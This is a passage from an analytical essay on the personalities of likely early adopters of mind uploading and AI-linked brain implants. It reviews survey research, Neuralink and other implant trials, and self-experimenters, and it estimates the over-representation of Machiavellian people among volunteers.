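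The result for Machiavellianism held up when the researchers included all three dark traits in one model, although that model fitted the data less well. The Graz surveys also found a similar link. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that impulsive people care little about a technology that might bring power only in the long run, whereas calculating people are willing to wait. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits Alexander Marbut's description of Machiavellian people as risk-averse.

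### Approving is not volunteering

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people with antisocial personalities might adopt uploading disproportionately. The survey does not show this, because all nine questions were about Henry. The question about how appealing his decision was came closest to measuring what participants wanted for themselves. Someone could rate Henry highly because they think adults may do what they like with their own bodies, yet be horrified at the thought of joining him. A participant might also want to be uploaded but rate him poorly for skipping the safety checks.

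The missing permits are a particular problem because approving of Henry also meant excusing him for breaking the rules, which manipulative people may have minded less. This could be tested by giving half the participants a version in which Henry waits for permission. If the link with Machiavellianism disappeared in that version, it would have had little to do with uploading. The story also ends as Henry wakes up, before he has gained any advantage over anyone, so the answers do not show what participants thought he might do with one.

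Machiavellianism may correlate less strongly with willingness to be uploaded than the 0.18 found for approval. As a rough calculation, suppose approval correlates at 0.5 with willingness, and manipulative people are more willing only because they approve more. The correlation between Machiavellianism and willingness would then be 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. It could also be higher than 0.18, if selfish people care little about what Henry does but a lot about what they could gain themselves. The 2022 Graz survey, which did ask people whether they would use uploading and other methods, found only weak links with the dark traits.

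Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked more directly about willingness to upload. Their 128 participants spent about 71 minutes on a website that used clips from a television comedy and a video game to follow two fictional uploads. Afterwards, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body were dying.

The participants also chose the three most appealing features of uploading from a list of 13. Being there for loved ones after death came first by a wide margin, with 165 points, while better cognitive abilities came joint ninth with 32. Participants could not choose gaining power or getting ahead of other people, because neither was on the list. Thornton and colleagues did not measure the dark triad either. But their results suggest that many early uploads might be dying people who wanted more time with their families. Such people would have little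 to lose from a dangerous procedure and would not be accepting it out of ambition.

### Science fiction, death and the soul

The same Finnish team had already tested several more ordinary explanations for why people approve of uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland, using similar stories. In all four, people who enjoyed science fiction were more favourable, and people who gave more weight to purity and decency in moral questions were less so. On seven-point scales, each extra point of interest in science fiction went with 0.1 to 0.3 points more approval in the final models.

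One of these studies, of 160 visitors to a Finnish library, also measured how much people valued power and a personality trait called honesty-humility. People who are willing to manipulate others for personal gain score low on this trait. Neither measure was significantly related to approval of mind uploading. That counts a little against the 2021 result, but a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.18 about four times in ten.

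The library visitors read different versions of the story, in which the scientist woke up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. If people approved of uploading as a route to superhuman power, they should have approved much less of the chimpanzee version. Approval did not differ significantly between the versions. Only about 40 people read each one, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that most people were reacting to the transfer itself.

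In a study of 221 other library visitors, people who were more anxious about death approved slightly more of uploading, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for sexual disgust. The researchers also report that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading, and infer that people see uploading as a way to prolong life. But according to their description of the questionnaire, a high score meant accepting suicide. If that description is correct, the finding is reversed, and people who believe in a right to end one's own life were more willing to let the scientist give up his body.

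*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) uses the same 1,007 people as the 2021 survey, so it is not an independent check on that survey, and the researchers describe these analyses as exploratory. Average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among people who were sure there is no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers. Non-believers may have more to gain from a machine meant to keep them alive. Believers may also think that only God should decide when a life ends, or see the collapse of Henry's body as suicide. In the 2018 studies, religious people in the American sample were less favourable even after the researchers controlled for concern about purity, but there was no such separate link in the Finnish data.

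The 2023 paper also reports that people who felt their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things approved less of uploading. The correlation was −0.19, about as strong as the one with Machiavellianism among the same people. The team could as easily have warned that uploading appeals to people who feel insignificant. Neither paper tests whether the two links overlap. The 2021 model left out interest in science fiction, which might explain some of the link with Machiavellianism.

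The reasons that concern death do not apply well to implants, because a person with an implant will still die. Interest in science fiction is relevant to both, since in Graz it was also the best predictor of willingness to use passive enhancement.

### The people most likely to go first

Few participants in these surveys had probably thought much about uploading before. The first real volunteers would probably include many transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Some of them already argue for uploading and follow research on it. In 2021 Laakasuo and colleagues called for someone to repeat their study with transhumanists, and Laakasuo stressed to Dolan that the study was not about transhumanists. He thought most of them were probably utilitarians, but conceded that "official studies are lacking". He also suggested that callous people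 might use utilitarian arguments as a cover for wanting immortality themselves, which the survey did not test.

The pilot for the 2018 paper is slightly more relevant to this group. Because many supporters of uploading meet on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, the researchers asked 268 Americans how much they enjoyed reasoning things through. Those who enjoyed it more were less critical of uploading, but this link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for concern about purity. However, the participants were ordinary users of a paid survey website, not members of the forum.

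Repeating the 2021 survey unchanged among transhumanists might not reveal much. If nearly all of them approved of Henry, their approval scores would hardly vary, and even a strong link with Machiavellianism would be hard to detect. It would be more useful to ask how great a risk of death they would accept to be uploaded, and whether they would want to be among the first ten people or wait until thousands had gone first.

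## The first people to have brain implants

The Finnish participants judged a fictional scientist, and the Graz participants judged a hypothetical implant. Some people have implanted BCIs, but nearly all of them are severely paralysed. They could choose an implant only because they were ill or injured, and doctors decided which of them could receive one. A few healthy people have put electronics into their own fingers, nerves and, in one case, brain. They are closer to the people the argument is about, but nobody seems to have tested their personalities.

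### Patients so far

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and reads brain activity through fine threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the area that controls movement. Software turns the signals into cursor movements. The following patient numbers all come from the company. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French fan site's summary of the company's announcements, counts three operations in 2024, the first year. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026) puts the total at 12 by September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that Neuralink gave a figure of more than 30 in November 2026.

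Its rival Synchron avoids opening the skull. Surgeons pass a small mesh tube up the jugular vein until it rests against the part of the brain that controls movement. Ten volunteers in the United States and Australia received the first version, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. Some people have also received a second version, but Synchron stopped recruiting for its trial in late 2026 because a cable inside the body did not perform well enough. The company said it had found no safety problem.

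University teams began much earlier. BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, has tested implants since 2004. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin et al., 2023) covers the 14 people who had joined by 2021. One later participant is Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes how he talks through an implant although he can hardly move. Neurotech Reports judged in *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (June 2025) that Neuralink led in funding and publicity but was still far behind companies that had entered the field earlier.

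Nobody publishes a reliable worldwide count of people with implanted brain-computer interfaces. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that the groups in published studies are small and sometimes overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The total is probably a few hundred at most. Many more people have cochlear implants or brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, but those devices don't let the user operate a computer.

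### Who the trials let in

Neuralink's first trial, called PRIME, shows how much selection by others goes on. The copy of its registry entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE (PRIME)* gives a planned size of 15 patients and states that the trial takes no healthy volunteers. Candidates have to meet all these conditions:

| Subject | Condition for joining PRIME |
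|---|---|
| Paralysis | Very limited or no use of hands, wrists and arms for at least a year, without improvement, because of a spinal cord injury or ALS |
| Age | 22 to 75 |
| Life expectancy | At least 12 months |
| Support | A stable caregiver |
| Language | Able to communicate in English |
| Mental health | No psychiatric or psychological disorder |
| Physical health | No severe obesity, weakened immune system, or poorly controlled diabetes or epilepsy |
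| Brain and devices | No tumour, bleeding or unsuitable anatomy on a brain scan, no other active implant and no continuing need for MRI scans |
| Tobacco | No use |
| Doctor's judgement | No high surgical risk, and nothing else that the investigator thinks would make taking part unsafe |

None of these conditions directly concerns ruthlessness. The mental health condition might exclude somebody with a diagnosed personality disorder, but a manipulative person without a diagnosis would pass. Two other conditions may unintentionally select for personality. The tobacco rule presumably exists because smoking slows healing, but it may also remove some impulsive candidates, since smokers are more impulsive than non-smokers on average. Someone who has driven away everyone close to them will also find it harder to name a stable caregiver. If the screening changes the mix of personalities at all, it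 probably makes the group steadier and easier to live with.

Neuralink's next trial, LINK, will take a narrower group, American adults with severe paralysis caused by ALS. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), participants must have little or no hand movement and a reliable caregiver, and should expect to spend about 24 months in the study. LINK is a pivotal trial, the large final study that a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Neuralink has not announced how many people it will enroll.

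### What the patients wanted

The best-documented recipient is Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first, whom the journalist Ashlee Vance profiled for LIFE magazine. Arbaugh was paralysed from the neck down in an accident at a lake in 2016. He did not seek an implant. In Vance's *The Merge*, he recalls that a half-drunk friend rang him at midday and said he should sign up, and that he replied, "What the heck is Neuralink?"

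He then agreed to join the trial, partly because he wanted to send messages, browse the internet and play video games without a stick held in his mouth. He also felt that he was a burden on his family, and the trial offered him a purpose because it might help other disabled people later. He loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, too. The operation hardly worried him, except that his mother would suffer if it went wrong. He went ahead knowing that the first implant would be the worst Neuralink ever made.

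The cyborg motive fits the surveys, in which interest in science fiction predicted willingness better than the dark traits did. Healthy buyers could easily share that motive, but not the most practical one, because they can already use a computer. Arbaugh's account is also one man's memory, told to a journalist after he became famous. Researchers have interviewed BCI users more systematically, but their studies are small and mostly about what using a device is like. The studies were not designed to measure the dark triad, and no implant trial seems to have published scores for it.

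Such scores would be hard to interpret anyway. People with spinal injuries may differ from the public before anyone offers them an implant, because many were injured in road crashes, dives or falls, and people who enjoy physical risk have more of these accidents. ALS depends much less on how a person lives. A high average score for sensation seeking in a trial might therefore only reflect the number of accident victims in it. To study self-selection, researchers would have to compare patients who volunteered with patients who had the same condition but did not volunteer.

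Serious illness also makes ordinary people willing to accept implants. In *What would brain-computer interface users want?* (2011), Huggins, Wren and Gruis surveyed 61 people with ALS. Seventy-two per cent would have accepted implanted electrodes if the surgery were outpatient, and 41 per cent if it required a short hospital stay. When most of a group says yes, those who do cannot differ much from the group as a whole. Healthy people have far less to gain, so probably only a small minority would volunteer, and that minority could differ much more from healthy people in general.

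Patients can still show what an AI-linked implant would be like to use. Another Tesla Mag article describes a man in Neuralink's speech trial who thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. An AI agent based on Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, then carries out the task on his computer. This closely resembles AI-linked neural augmentation, except that the user has lost the ability to speak and got the device to regain it.

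The same article mentions that none of the engineers who write the speech software has an implant, although they know the device best and have the easiest access to it. The trials accept only patients, so this doesn't show whether the engineers would want one.

### Healthy people who chose an implant

Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, is probably the best-known healthy person to have had his nervous system connected to a computer. In 1998 a doctor put a chip in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights as he walked around his department. In 2002 surgeons in Oxford implanted an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his left forearm, where it stayed for about three months. From New York, he used signals from the nerve to move a robotic hand in Reading. His wife, Irena, had simpler electrodes put in her own arm so that the couple could exchange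 pulses between their nervous systems.

Warwick was open about his motives. "I was born human," he wrote in *Cyborg 1.0* (2000), an article for Wired, "But this was an accident of fate". He was curious about what a connected nervous system would feel like, and he also made an argument close to the modern case for merging with AI. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he warned that machines more intelligent than people could come to dominate them, and he later presented cyborgs as a way for humans to keep up. He has predicted in interviews that people who refuse upgrades will become a kind of subspecies.

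That prediction may express a wish for superiority, but it could equally be a warning. British journalists nicknamed Warwick "Captain Cyborg" and accused him of courting publicity. That doesn't show that he was a narcissist, because anyone who goes first with a strange technology will get attention, whether or not they want it. He also worked with surgeons and published his results in a medical journal, so whatever his character, other people could examine what he was doing.

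The neurologist Phil Kennedy went much further. In the 1990s he was among the first to implant electrodes in paralysed people to let them control a computer. He later wanted to decode speech, which required recordings from somebody who could still talk, so that he could match brain cell activity to particular sounds. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer allowed him to use his electrodes in new patients, his money was running out, and he feared that decades of work would be wasted. As Piore (2015) describes in *To Study the Brain, a Doctor Puts Himself Under the Knife*, Kennedy flew to Belize in 2014 and paid a surgeon to implant the electrodes in his own healthy brain.

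When he woke up, he could not speak properly. His speech returned, and after a second operation he spent several weeks recording his brain activity while he said sounds and words aloud and then imagined saying them. But the wound in his scalp did not close, and surgeons in Georgia had to remove most of the hardware. He appears to be the only healthy person to have had BCI electrodes implanted in the brain.

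Kennedy accepted a danger that few people would, both to help research on patients who could not speak and to save his life's work. Neither motive suggests callousness. The FDA's refusal protected other patients from the device, but Kennedy avoided it by going abroad. If regulators in rich countries refuse implants to healthy people, the first healthy users will be people prepared to do the same. They would probably be unusually determined, tolerant of risk and, like the regular stimulant users in Zurich, untroubled by rules. A ban could therefore make the first group smaller but less like the general population.

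A larger group has chosen much simpler implants. Some hobbyists, who often call themselves grinders or biohackers, have small magnets put in their fingertips so they can feel the vibration of nearby electrical equipment. Others have a chip the size of a grain of rice injected into the hand to open doors or store contact details. Most doctors will not implant either device, so people go to body piercers or operate on themselves, often without an anaesthetic. Several thousand Swedes have had chips injected. In 2017 the Wisconsin company Three Square Market offered chips to its staff, and several dozen accepted.

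Heffernan, Vetere and Chang interviewed people with such implants for *You Put What, Where?* (2016). Many mentioned convenience, since a chip in the hand can't be left at home like a key. Others were curious about a new sense or liked the idea of improving the body. Power over other people was not a prominent theme, but a chip that opens an office door gives its owner little power over anyone. Interviewees may also have been more willing to mention convenience than a desire for power.

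There seem to be no published dark triad or power motive scores for this group either. The nearest substitute is research on tattoos, which also involve pain and a lasting change to the body for no medical reason. *Personality differences between tattooed and non-tattooed individuals* (Swami, Pietschnig and colleagues, 2012) compared 540 people in Austria and Germany. Those with tattoos were more outgoing and scored higher on experience seeking and the need to be unique, but the differences were modest. Because tattoos are now so common, people with magnets in their fingers probably have more unusual personalities than tattooed people do.

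The office workers who got chips had to do far less than Kennedy. Their employer offered the chip, the procedure took seconds and their colleagues were having it done too. Hardly any of them would have flown to Belize for it. The character of the first healthy implant users may depend on whether getting an implant is more like accepting an offer at work alongside colleagues or more like flying to Belize, as Kennedy did.

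### Plans for healthy customers

Neuralink's founders always intended to go beyond medicine. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, says that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for mental or physical enhancement once the device has proved consistently safe in patients. In September 2025, the company's president, DJ Seo, said that an otherwise healthy person might receive one in about three or four years, which would mean late 2028 or 2029. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Neuralink was telling investors it expected to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031, though mainly for medical purposes.

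Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman, announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. Its name recalls Altman's old idea of merging with AI. It wants to connect people with AI systems without putting electrodes into brain tissue, and plans to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules to communicate with brain cells. It describes itself as a research laboratory and has given no date for a product. If its approach works, it would support Hyperdimensional's guess that merging may need only non-invasive devices.

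The founders may be among the first users. Musk said in 2022 that he intended to have a Neuralink implant one day, and Altman told reporters in 2025 that he would like to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond. Personality research on ordinary volunteers would be of little help with such cases. Founders who received early devices would already have great power. They would also control the companies that made the devices, so by deciding to volunteer they would be approving themselves as recipients, and they could have a say in who came next.

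Neuralink cannot sell its implant yet. The FDA has allowed the LINK trial but has not approved the implant, and Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that a successful trial would not guarantee approval. After the trial, the company must apply for premarket approval, which the FDA requires for the riskiest devices. unwire.hk cites a US government commission's estimate that the review of a new brain implant may take 12 to 18 months.

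If the first LINK patients have surgery in early 2027, Neuralink follows them for the full 24 months before it applies, and the review takes as long as the commission expects, approval would come in 2030. It could come sooner if the FDA accepted a shorter follow-up, but it could also come much later. Synchron was preparing its own pivotal trial for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), but the faulty cable interrupted its work five months later. Neuralink has had a hardware problem too. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out within weeks of his operation, and he lost much of his cursor control until engineers changed the software.

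Even then, the FDA would have approved the implant only for paralysed people. It weighs a device's risks against its benefits for a particular use, and a risk of infection or bleeding that is worth taking to regain speech may not be worth it to answer e-mail faster. Tu also found that researchers had not followed recipients consistently over the long term and had little data from removed devices. An operation that seems safe after two years might not be safe after 20, which matters more to a healthy 30-year-old than to someone with ALS.

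Healthy people could get implants sooner by other routes. American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not approved, so once an implant is on sale for paralysis, a healthy person might need only a willing surgeon. Neuralink could also ask permission for a small trial in healthy volunteers before the device goes on sale. Seo's date would probably require something like this, because it falls before the approval date in the calculation above. A clinic abroad could also offer the operation, as one did for Kennedy. Screening would vary widely between these routes. A trial would probably have a long list of conditions like PRIME's, while a private surgeon might check little more than the patient's health and ability to pay.

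A bigger obstacle may be that current implants would do almost nothing for a healthy buyer. An able-bodied person using a mouse scores about 8 to 10 bits a second on Neuralink's cursor test, according to Tesla Mag. Several Neuralink patients have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 bits a second in his first week. Patients have also typed at up to 40 words a minute, about the speed of an average typist, by imagining finger movements. These speeds are a remarkable improvement for someone who cannot move their hands, but a healthy person can already reach about the same speeds with a mouse and keyboard, without brain surgery.

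Anyone healthy who wanted such an implant today would therefore need a reason other than getting ahead, such as curiosity, Arbaugh's pleasure in being a cyborg, or Kennedy's wish to finish an experiment. People who mainly want power would have good reason to wait until an implant offered a real advantage, so the worry about power-hungry first users may apply less to the first healthy recipients than to the first buyers of a device that clearly works.

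### How many people say they want one

The best-known survey of public opinion on brain chips dates from November 2021, when Pew Research Center asked American adults about chips that would let people process information much more quickly and accurately. *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reported that 56 per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13 per cent thought it would be good and the rest were not sure. Twenty per cent said they would want a chip themselves, and 78 per cent said they would not. However, 77 per cent favoured using implants to help paralysed people move.

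Twenty per cent of Pew's respondents would have wanted a chip, but only 13 per cent thought the technology a good idea, so some would have wanted one despite thinking it bad for society or being unsure. Pew's published totals do not show whether these people were selfish. They might have feared being left behind, or have wanted a chip without having decided how the technology would affect society. Giving the same respondents a dark triad questionnaire could show whether those who wanted a chip despite expecting it to harm society were more callous than the rest.

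The 20 per cent is close to the 23 per cent who accepted an implant in the second 2026 study from Graz. Twenty per cent of American adults would be about 50 million people, so the first thousand recipients would be one in every 50,000 of them.

In an earlier Pew survey, in 2016, 32 per cent of Americans said they would want a chip that improved their concentration and information processing. The fall to 20 per cent may reflect a real change of mind or the different wording. In the later survey, just over half said they would find the chips more acceptable if they did not require surgery, which suggests that a product like the one Merge Labs is planning could attract many people who would refuse Neuralink's.

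Pew ran both surveys before Neuralink's first operation on a person and before ChatGPT made AI systems familiar. Since then, the public has seen paralysed people use implants successfully and has had reasons to both want and fear a closer connection with AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the question with a representative sample.

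## What the cases share and how large the skew could be

No study has measured how the people keenest to have an implant differ from everyone else. The eight cases still support a rough estimate for Machiavellianism, the dark trait that researchers have most often linked to enhancement. If the keenest 1 per cent of the population came forward, most would have ordinary scores, but highly manipulative people would be perhaps two to five times as common among them as in the population as a whole.

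### Eight cases side by side

Some of the sizes in the table are standardised differences (d) and others are correlations (r), so the numbers are not directly comparable.

| Case | What was on offer | Behaviour or opinion | Traits over-represented | Size | Who did the selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison study | $70 a day to take part in a study of prison life | Behaviour | Aggressiveness, social dominance, narcissism, Machiavellianism | d = 0.56 to 0.87 | Applicants, then researchers who excluded men with a record of crime or mental illness |
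| Leadership | Influence and status | Behaviour | Power motive, narcissism | r = 0.16 for narcissism | Leaders themselves, plus colleagues, employers or voters |
| Government career | A public salary and, in some places, bribes | Mostly opinion | Dishonesty in India, honesty in Denmark | d = 0.17 and −0.26 | Students |
| Risky drug study | Payment for an amphetamine injection and brain scans | Behaviour | Sensation seeking | d = 0.82 | Volunteers, after health checks |
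| Stimulants for study | Help with concentration | Behaviour | Dislike of rules, Machiavellianism, impulsivity | d = 0.53 to 0.84 | Users, though researchers excluded heavy users of other drugs |
| Enhancement surveys | Imagined drugs, brain stimulation and implants | Opinion | Interest in science fiction, Machiavellianism | r = 0.27 to 0.31 and 0.14 to 0.25 | Nobody |
| Mind uploading | A story about a scientist who uploads himself | Opinion | Low sexual disgust, utilitarian judgement, Machiavellianism | r = 0.18 for Machiavellianism | Nobody |
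| First brain implants | Control of a computer by thought | Behaviour | Not measured | – | Mostly trial doctors |

Researchers found a difference in all seven cases where they measured character, but the trait varied and usually suited the offer. Volunteers for a study of prison life were more aggressive, people who agreed to an amphetamine injection liked intense experiences, and people who took a prescription drug without a prescription disliked rules. Older experiments that Carnahan and McFarland review show how specific the match can be. Sensation seekers were more likely than others to volunteer for studies that sounded exciting, but not for dull ones. Students who believed that the world rewards good deeds were more likely to volunteer just before their exams, but not at other times.

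Machiavellianism comes closest to being a trait that all the cases share. Scores were higher among the prison volunteers and the regular stimulant users in Zurich, and manipulative people gave more favourable answers in the surveys by Mayor and colleagues, Grinschgl and colleagues and Laakasuo and colleagues. The pattern may look stronger than it is, because researchers tended to measure the trait where they expected to find it. Neither the dice games nor the amphetamine study measured it, and the pooled research on leaders gave inconsistent results. There is less evidence that the first users would be hungry for power than that they would be manipulative, because only the leadership research measured the power motive directly.

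The largest differences come from the smallest groups: 30 prison volunteers, 49 people who agreed to the amphetamine study and 25 stimulant users. In a small study only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so published results from small samples tend to be too high. The differences may also be large because people who act on an interest are a more select group than people who only report one on a survey, and even a weak correlation can produce a sizeable gap if the group is select enough.

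### From a correlation to a group of volunteers

Suppose everyone in a population has one score for willingness to get an implant and another for Machiavellianism. Both scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. The most willing fraction p of the population volunteers. Three steps give the volunteers' average Machiavellianism.

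1. Find the cut-off z, the willingness score that only a fraction p of people exceed. For p = 1 per cent, z is 2.33.
2. Find the average willingness of the people above the cut-off. This is φ(z)/p, where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at z. Here it is 0.0267/0.01 = 2.67.
3. Multiply by r, because people who are one standard deviation more willing are, on average, r standard deviations more Machiavellian.

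The second step works because the willingness of everyone above the cut-off, added up, is the integral of xφ(x) from z upwards, which equals φ(z). Dividing by p turns that total into an average. With r = 0.20, the figure from the first of the two 2026 Graz studies, the result is

shift = r × φ(z)/p = 0.20 × 2.67 = 0.53.

So the average volunteer would be about half a standard deviation more Machiavellian than the average person, which is close to the gaps for the prison volunteers (0.56) and the Zurich stimulant users (0.64). Those two estimates are too imprecise to confirm the calculation, but the weak correlations in the surveys could be consistent with the medium-sized gaps in behaviour.

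The average says little about extreme scorers, so the next step is to work out how many volunteers would be at least two standard deviations above the population's average. Volunteers would vary almost as much as everyone else. Writing k for φ(z)/p, their standard deviation is

√(1 − r²k(k − z)) = √(1 − 0.04 × 2.67 × 0.34) = 0.98.

A score two standard deviations above the population average is therefore (2 − 0.53)/0.98 = 1.49 of the volunteers' own standard deviations above their average. If the volunteers' scores follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of them would score above that point, compared with 2.3 per cent of the population, making very high scorers three times as common as usual. But 93 of every 100 volunteers would score below it, and 29 of every 100 would be less Machiavellian than the average person.

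Correcting for unreliable questionnaires makes the estimate larger. The correction divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* gives reliabilities of 0.80 for Machiavellianism and 0.70 for willingness to use passive methods, so the corrected correlation is 0.20/√(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.27. If the reliability for Machiavellianism were only 0.60, perhaps because four statements cover the trait poorly, and the reliability for willingness stayed at 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.31.

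| Correlation | Average shift if 1% come forward | Very high scorers if 1% come forward | Average shift if 10% come forward | Very high scorers if 10% come forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, as measured | 0.53 | 6.8% | 0.35 | 4.7% |
| 0.27, corrected with the published reliabilities | 0.72 | 9.3% | 0.47 | 5.8% |
| 0.31, pessimistic correction | 0.83 | 11.0% | 0.54 | 6.5% |

The mind-uploading survey gives some reason to doubt the bottom row. Laakasuo and colleagues gave a longer Machiavellianism questionnaire to five times as many people. Their measures had reliabilities of 0.83 for Machiavellianism and 0.91 for approval, so correcting the correlation of 0.18 for measurement error raises it only to about 0.21. However, they measured approval of someone else's upload, not willingness to be uploaded.

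Chance matters at least as much as measurement error. With 203 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Graz correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.33. If 1 per cent of people volunteered, a correlation of 0.07 would imply that 3.5 per cent of volunteers were very high scorers, and a correlation of 0.33 would imply 12 per cent.

A "very high" score is also less alarming than it sounds. Participants in Graz rated each statement about manipulating people from 1 (not true at all) to 9 (exactly true). The average was 2.79 and the standard deviation 1.21, so a person two standard deviations above average scored 2.79 + 2 × 1.21 = 5.21, just above the scale's midpoint of 5. Some people with that score may be ruthless, but others may just be more willing than most to admit that they flatter people to get what they want.

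### Where the estimate could be wrong

The correlation of 0.20 comes from people who risked nothing by saying yes. If stated willingness correlated at 0.5 with actually coming forward, and was the only link between manipulativeness and coming forward, those two would correlate at 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. Very high scorers would then make up about 4 per cent of the keenest 1 per cent, instead of 7 per cent.

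The figure could fall by a similar amount because the 0.20 is a correlation with willingness averaged over four methods. Willingness to have an implant had a correlation of only 0.44 with what the four methods have in common. If Machiavellianism is linked only to that, and not to anything specific to implants, its correlation with willingness to have an implant is about 0.20/√0.70 × 0.44 = 0.11.

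Stated opinions are some guide to action. The Danish students' job preferences predicted where they later worked. Sattler and Schunck asked German employees whether they had used enhancement drugs and whether they would be willing to, and personality was related to both answers. The link with personality can also be stronger for actions than for opinions. If healthy people had to mislead a doctor or break a law to get an implant, manipulative people might be more willing to do so, and the skew among actual recipients could be larger than the surveys suggest.

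The calculation also assumes that the relationship stays linear among the keenest people, where there are hardly any data, since one per cent of the Graz sample is two people. The researchers looked for curved relationships in their second study and found none, but that study didn't include the dark triad.

If the skew came entirely from gentle people staying away, it could only be small. Suppose that the least manipulative third of the population never volunteers and everyone else is equally likely to. Very high scorers would then make up 2.3/(2/3) = 3.4 per cent of the volunteers, however few people came forward. The amphetamine study roughly fits this pattern, since most of the cautious people refused to join. The skew could be larger if a few extremely manipulative people saw an implant as a route to power and wanted it far more than a straight-line trend would predict. A survey of 200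 people would almost certainly miss them.

The real scores also don't follow a bell curve. The lowest possible Machiavellianism score in Graz was 1, only 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so low scores must bunch together and high scores can lie further from the average. More than 2.3 per cent of all participants may therefore have been in the top group. The calculation is a better guide to how much more common such people would be among volunteers than to their exact percentage.

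Gatekeepers add a second round of selection, and the same formula applies to it. Suppose a personality test correlates at 0.3 with true Machiavellianism among applicants. If a clinic used it to turn away the worst-scoring half, the average Machiavellianism of those accepted would be lower by 0.3 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.24 standard deviations, where 0.80 is φ(z)/p for p = 50 per cent. That is less than half of the original shift of 0.53. To remove the whole shift, the clinic would have to accept only about 9 per cent of applicants. A free trial with a long waiting list could be that selective, but a company that needed customers probably could not.

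Selection can also make the skew worse. If doctors chose the half of applicants who impressed them most, and manipulative people were slightly better at impressing them (a correlation of 0.2), the shift would grow from 0.53 to about 0.69. Selectors can mistake a warning sign for a qualification. Carnahan and McFarland quote a guard at Abu Ghraib, not accused of abuse, who thought the abusers had been chosen "because of their correction officer experience".

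### As implants become safer and more common

The skew should shrink as more people get implants, because each new group of users is less strongly self-selected than the one before. The next table applies the correlation of 0.20 to a country with 100 million adults.

| Adults with an implant | Average shift in Machiavellianism | Very high scorers among users | Number of very high scorers with an implant |
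|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 10,000) | 0.79 | 11% | 1,100 |
| 1 million (1%) | 0.53 | 6.8% | 68,000 |
| 10 million (10%) | 0.35 | 4.7% | 470,000 |
| 50 million (50%) | 0.16 | 3.1% | 1.6 million |
| 100 million (everyone) | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3 million |

Increasing the number of users from 10,000 to a million removes only a third of the shift. The top row is the least reliable, because it depends most on the relationship staying linear among the keenest people. But it covers the people who would have the largest lead over everyone else, since 9,999 in 10,000 adults would not yet have an implant.

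The last column moves in the opposite direction, because wider use gives the device to many more manipulative people even as it makes the typical user more ordinary. Which of these matters depends on how an implant could do harm. If the danger is that a small group gains control while nobody else can compete, it should ease as the device spreads. If a single user could do great damage alone, for example by using the AI system to attack computer networks, every additional high scorer adds to the risk.

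The table keeps the correlation fixed, but it would probably change as the technology did. Appetite for risk should matter most at the beginning. In the amphetamine study, the 43 per cent of people who agreed to take part scored higher on sensation seeking than the rest, a gap equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47 with willingness (confidence interval roughly 0.25 to 0.65). If that correlation applied to an early implant, the keenest 1 per cent would be 0.47 × 2.67 = 1.25 standard deviations above average on sensation seeking. That shift is more than twice the one estimated for Machiavellianism, so the first users would probably stand out more for their love of risk than for manipulativeness. Once implants were routine, they might attract sensation seekers no more than the dull studies did.

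Manipulative people might arrive later, if they are as averse to risk as Alexander Marbut believes. If the correlation between Machiavellianism and willingness rose from 0.05 when one adult in 10,000 had an implant to 0.25 when 1 per cent did, the shift in users' average Machiavellianism would grow from 0.05 × 3.96 = 0.20 to 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67, even though the group would be a hundred times larger. The shift would fall only later, as the device reached the wider public. A study of the first few hundred recipients could therefore underestimate the skew among the next million.

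Self-selection would weaken if employers expected staff to have implants, because some people who had never much wanted one would get it to keep their jobs. But this pressure could vary by occupation. If banks and armies adopted implants before schools and hospitals, the character of early users would depend on who had already chosen to work in finance or the military.

### The average user and the rare dangerous one

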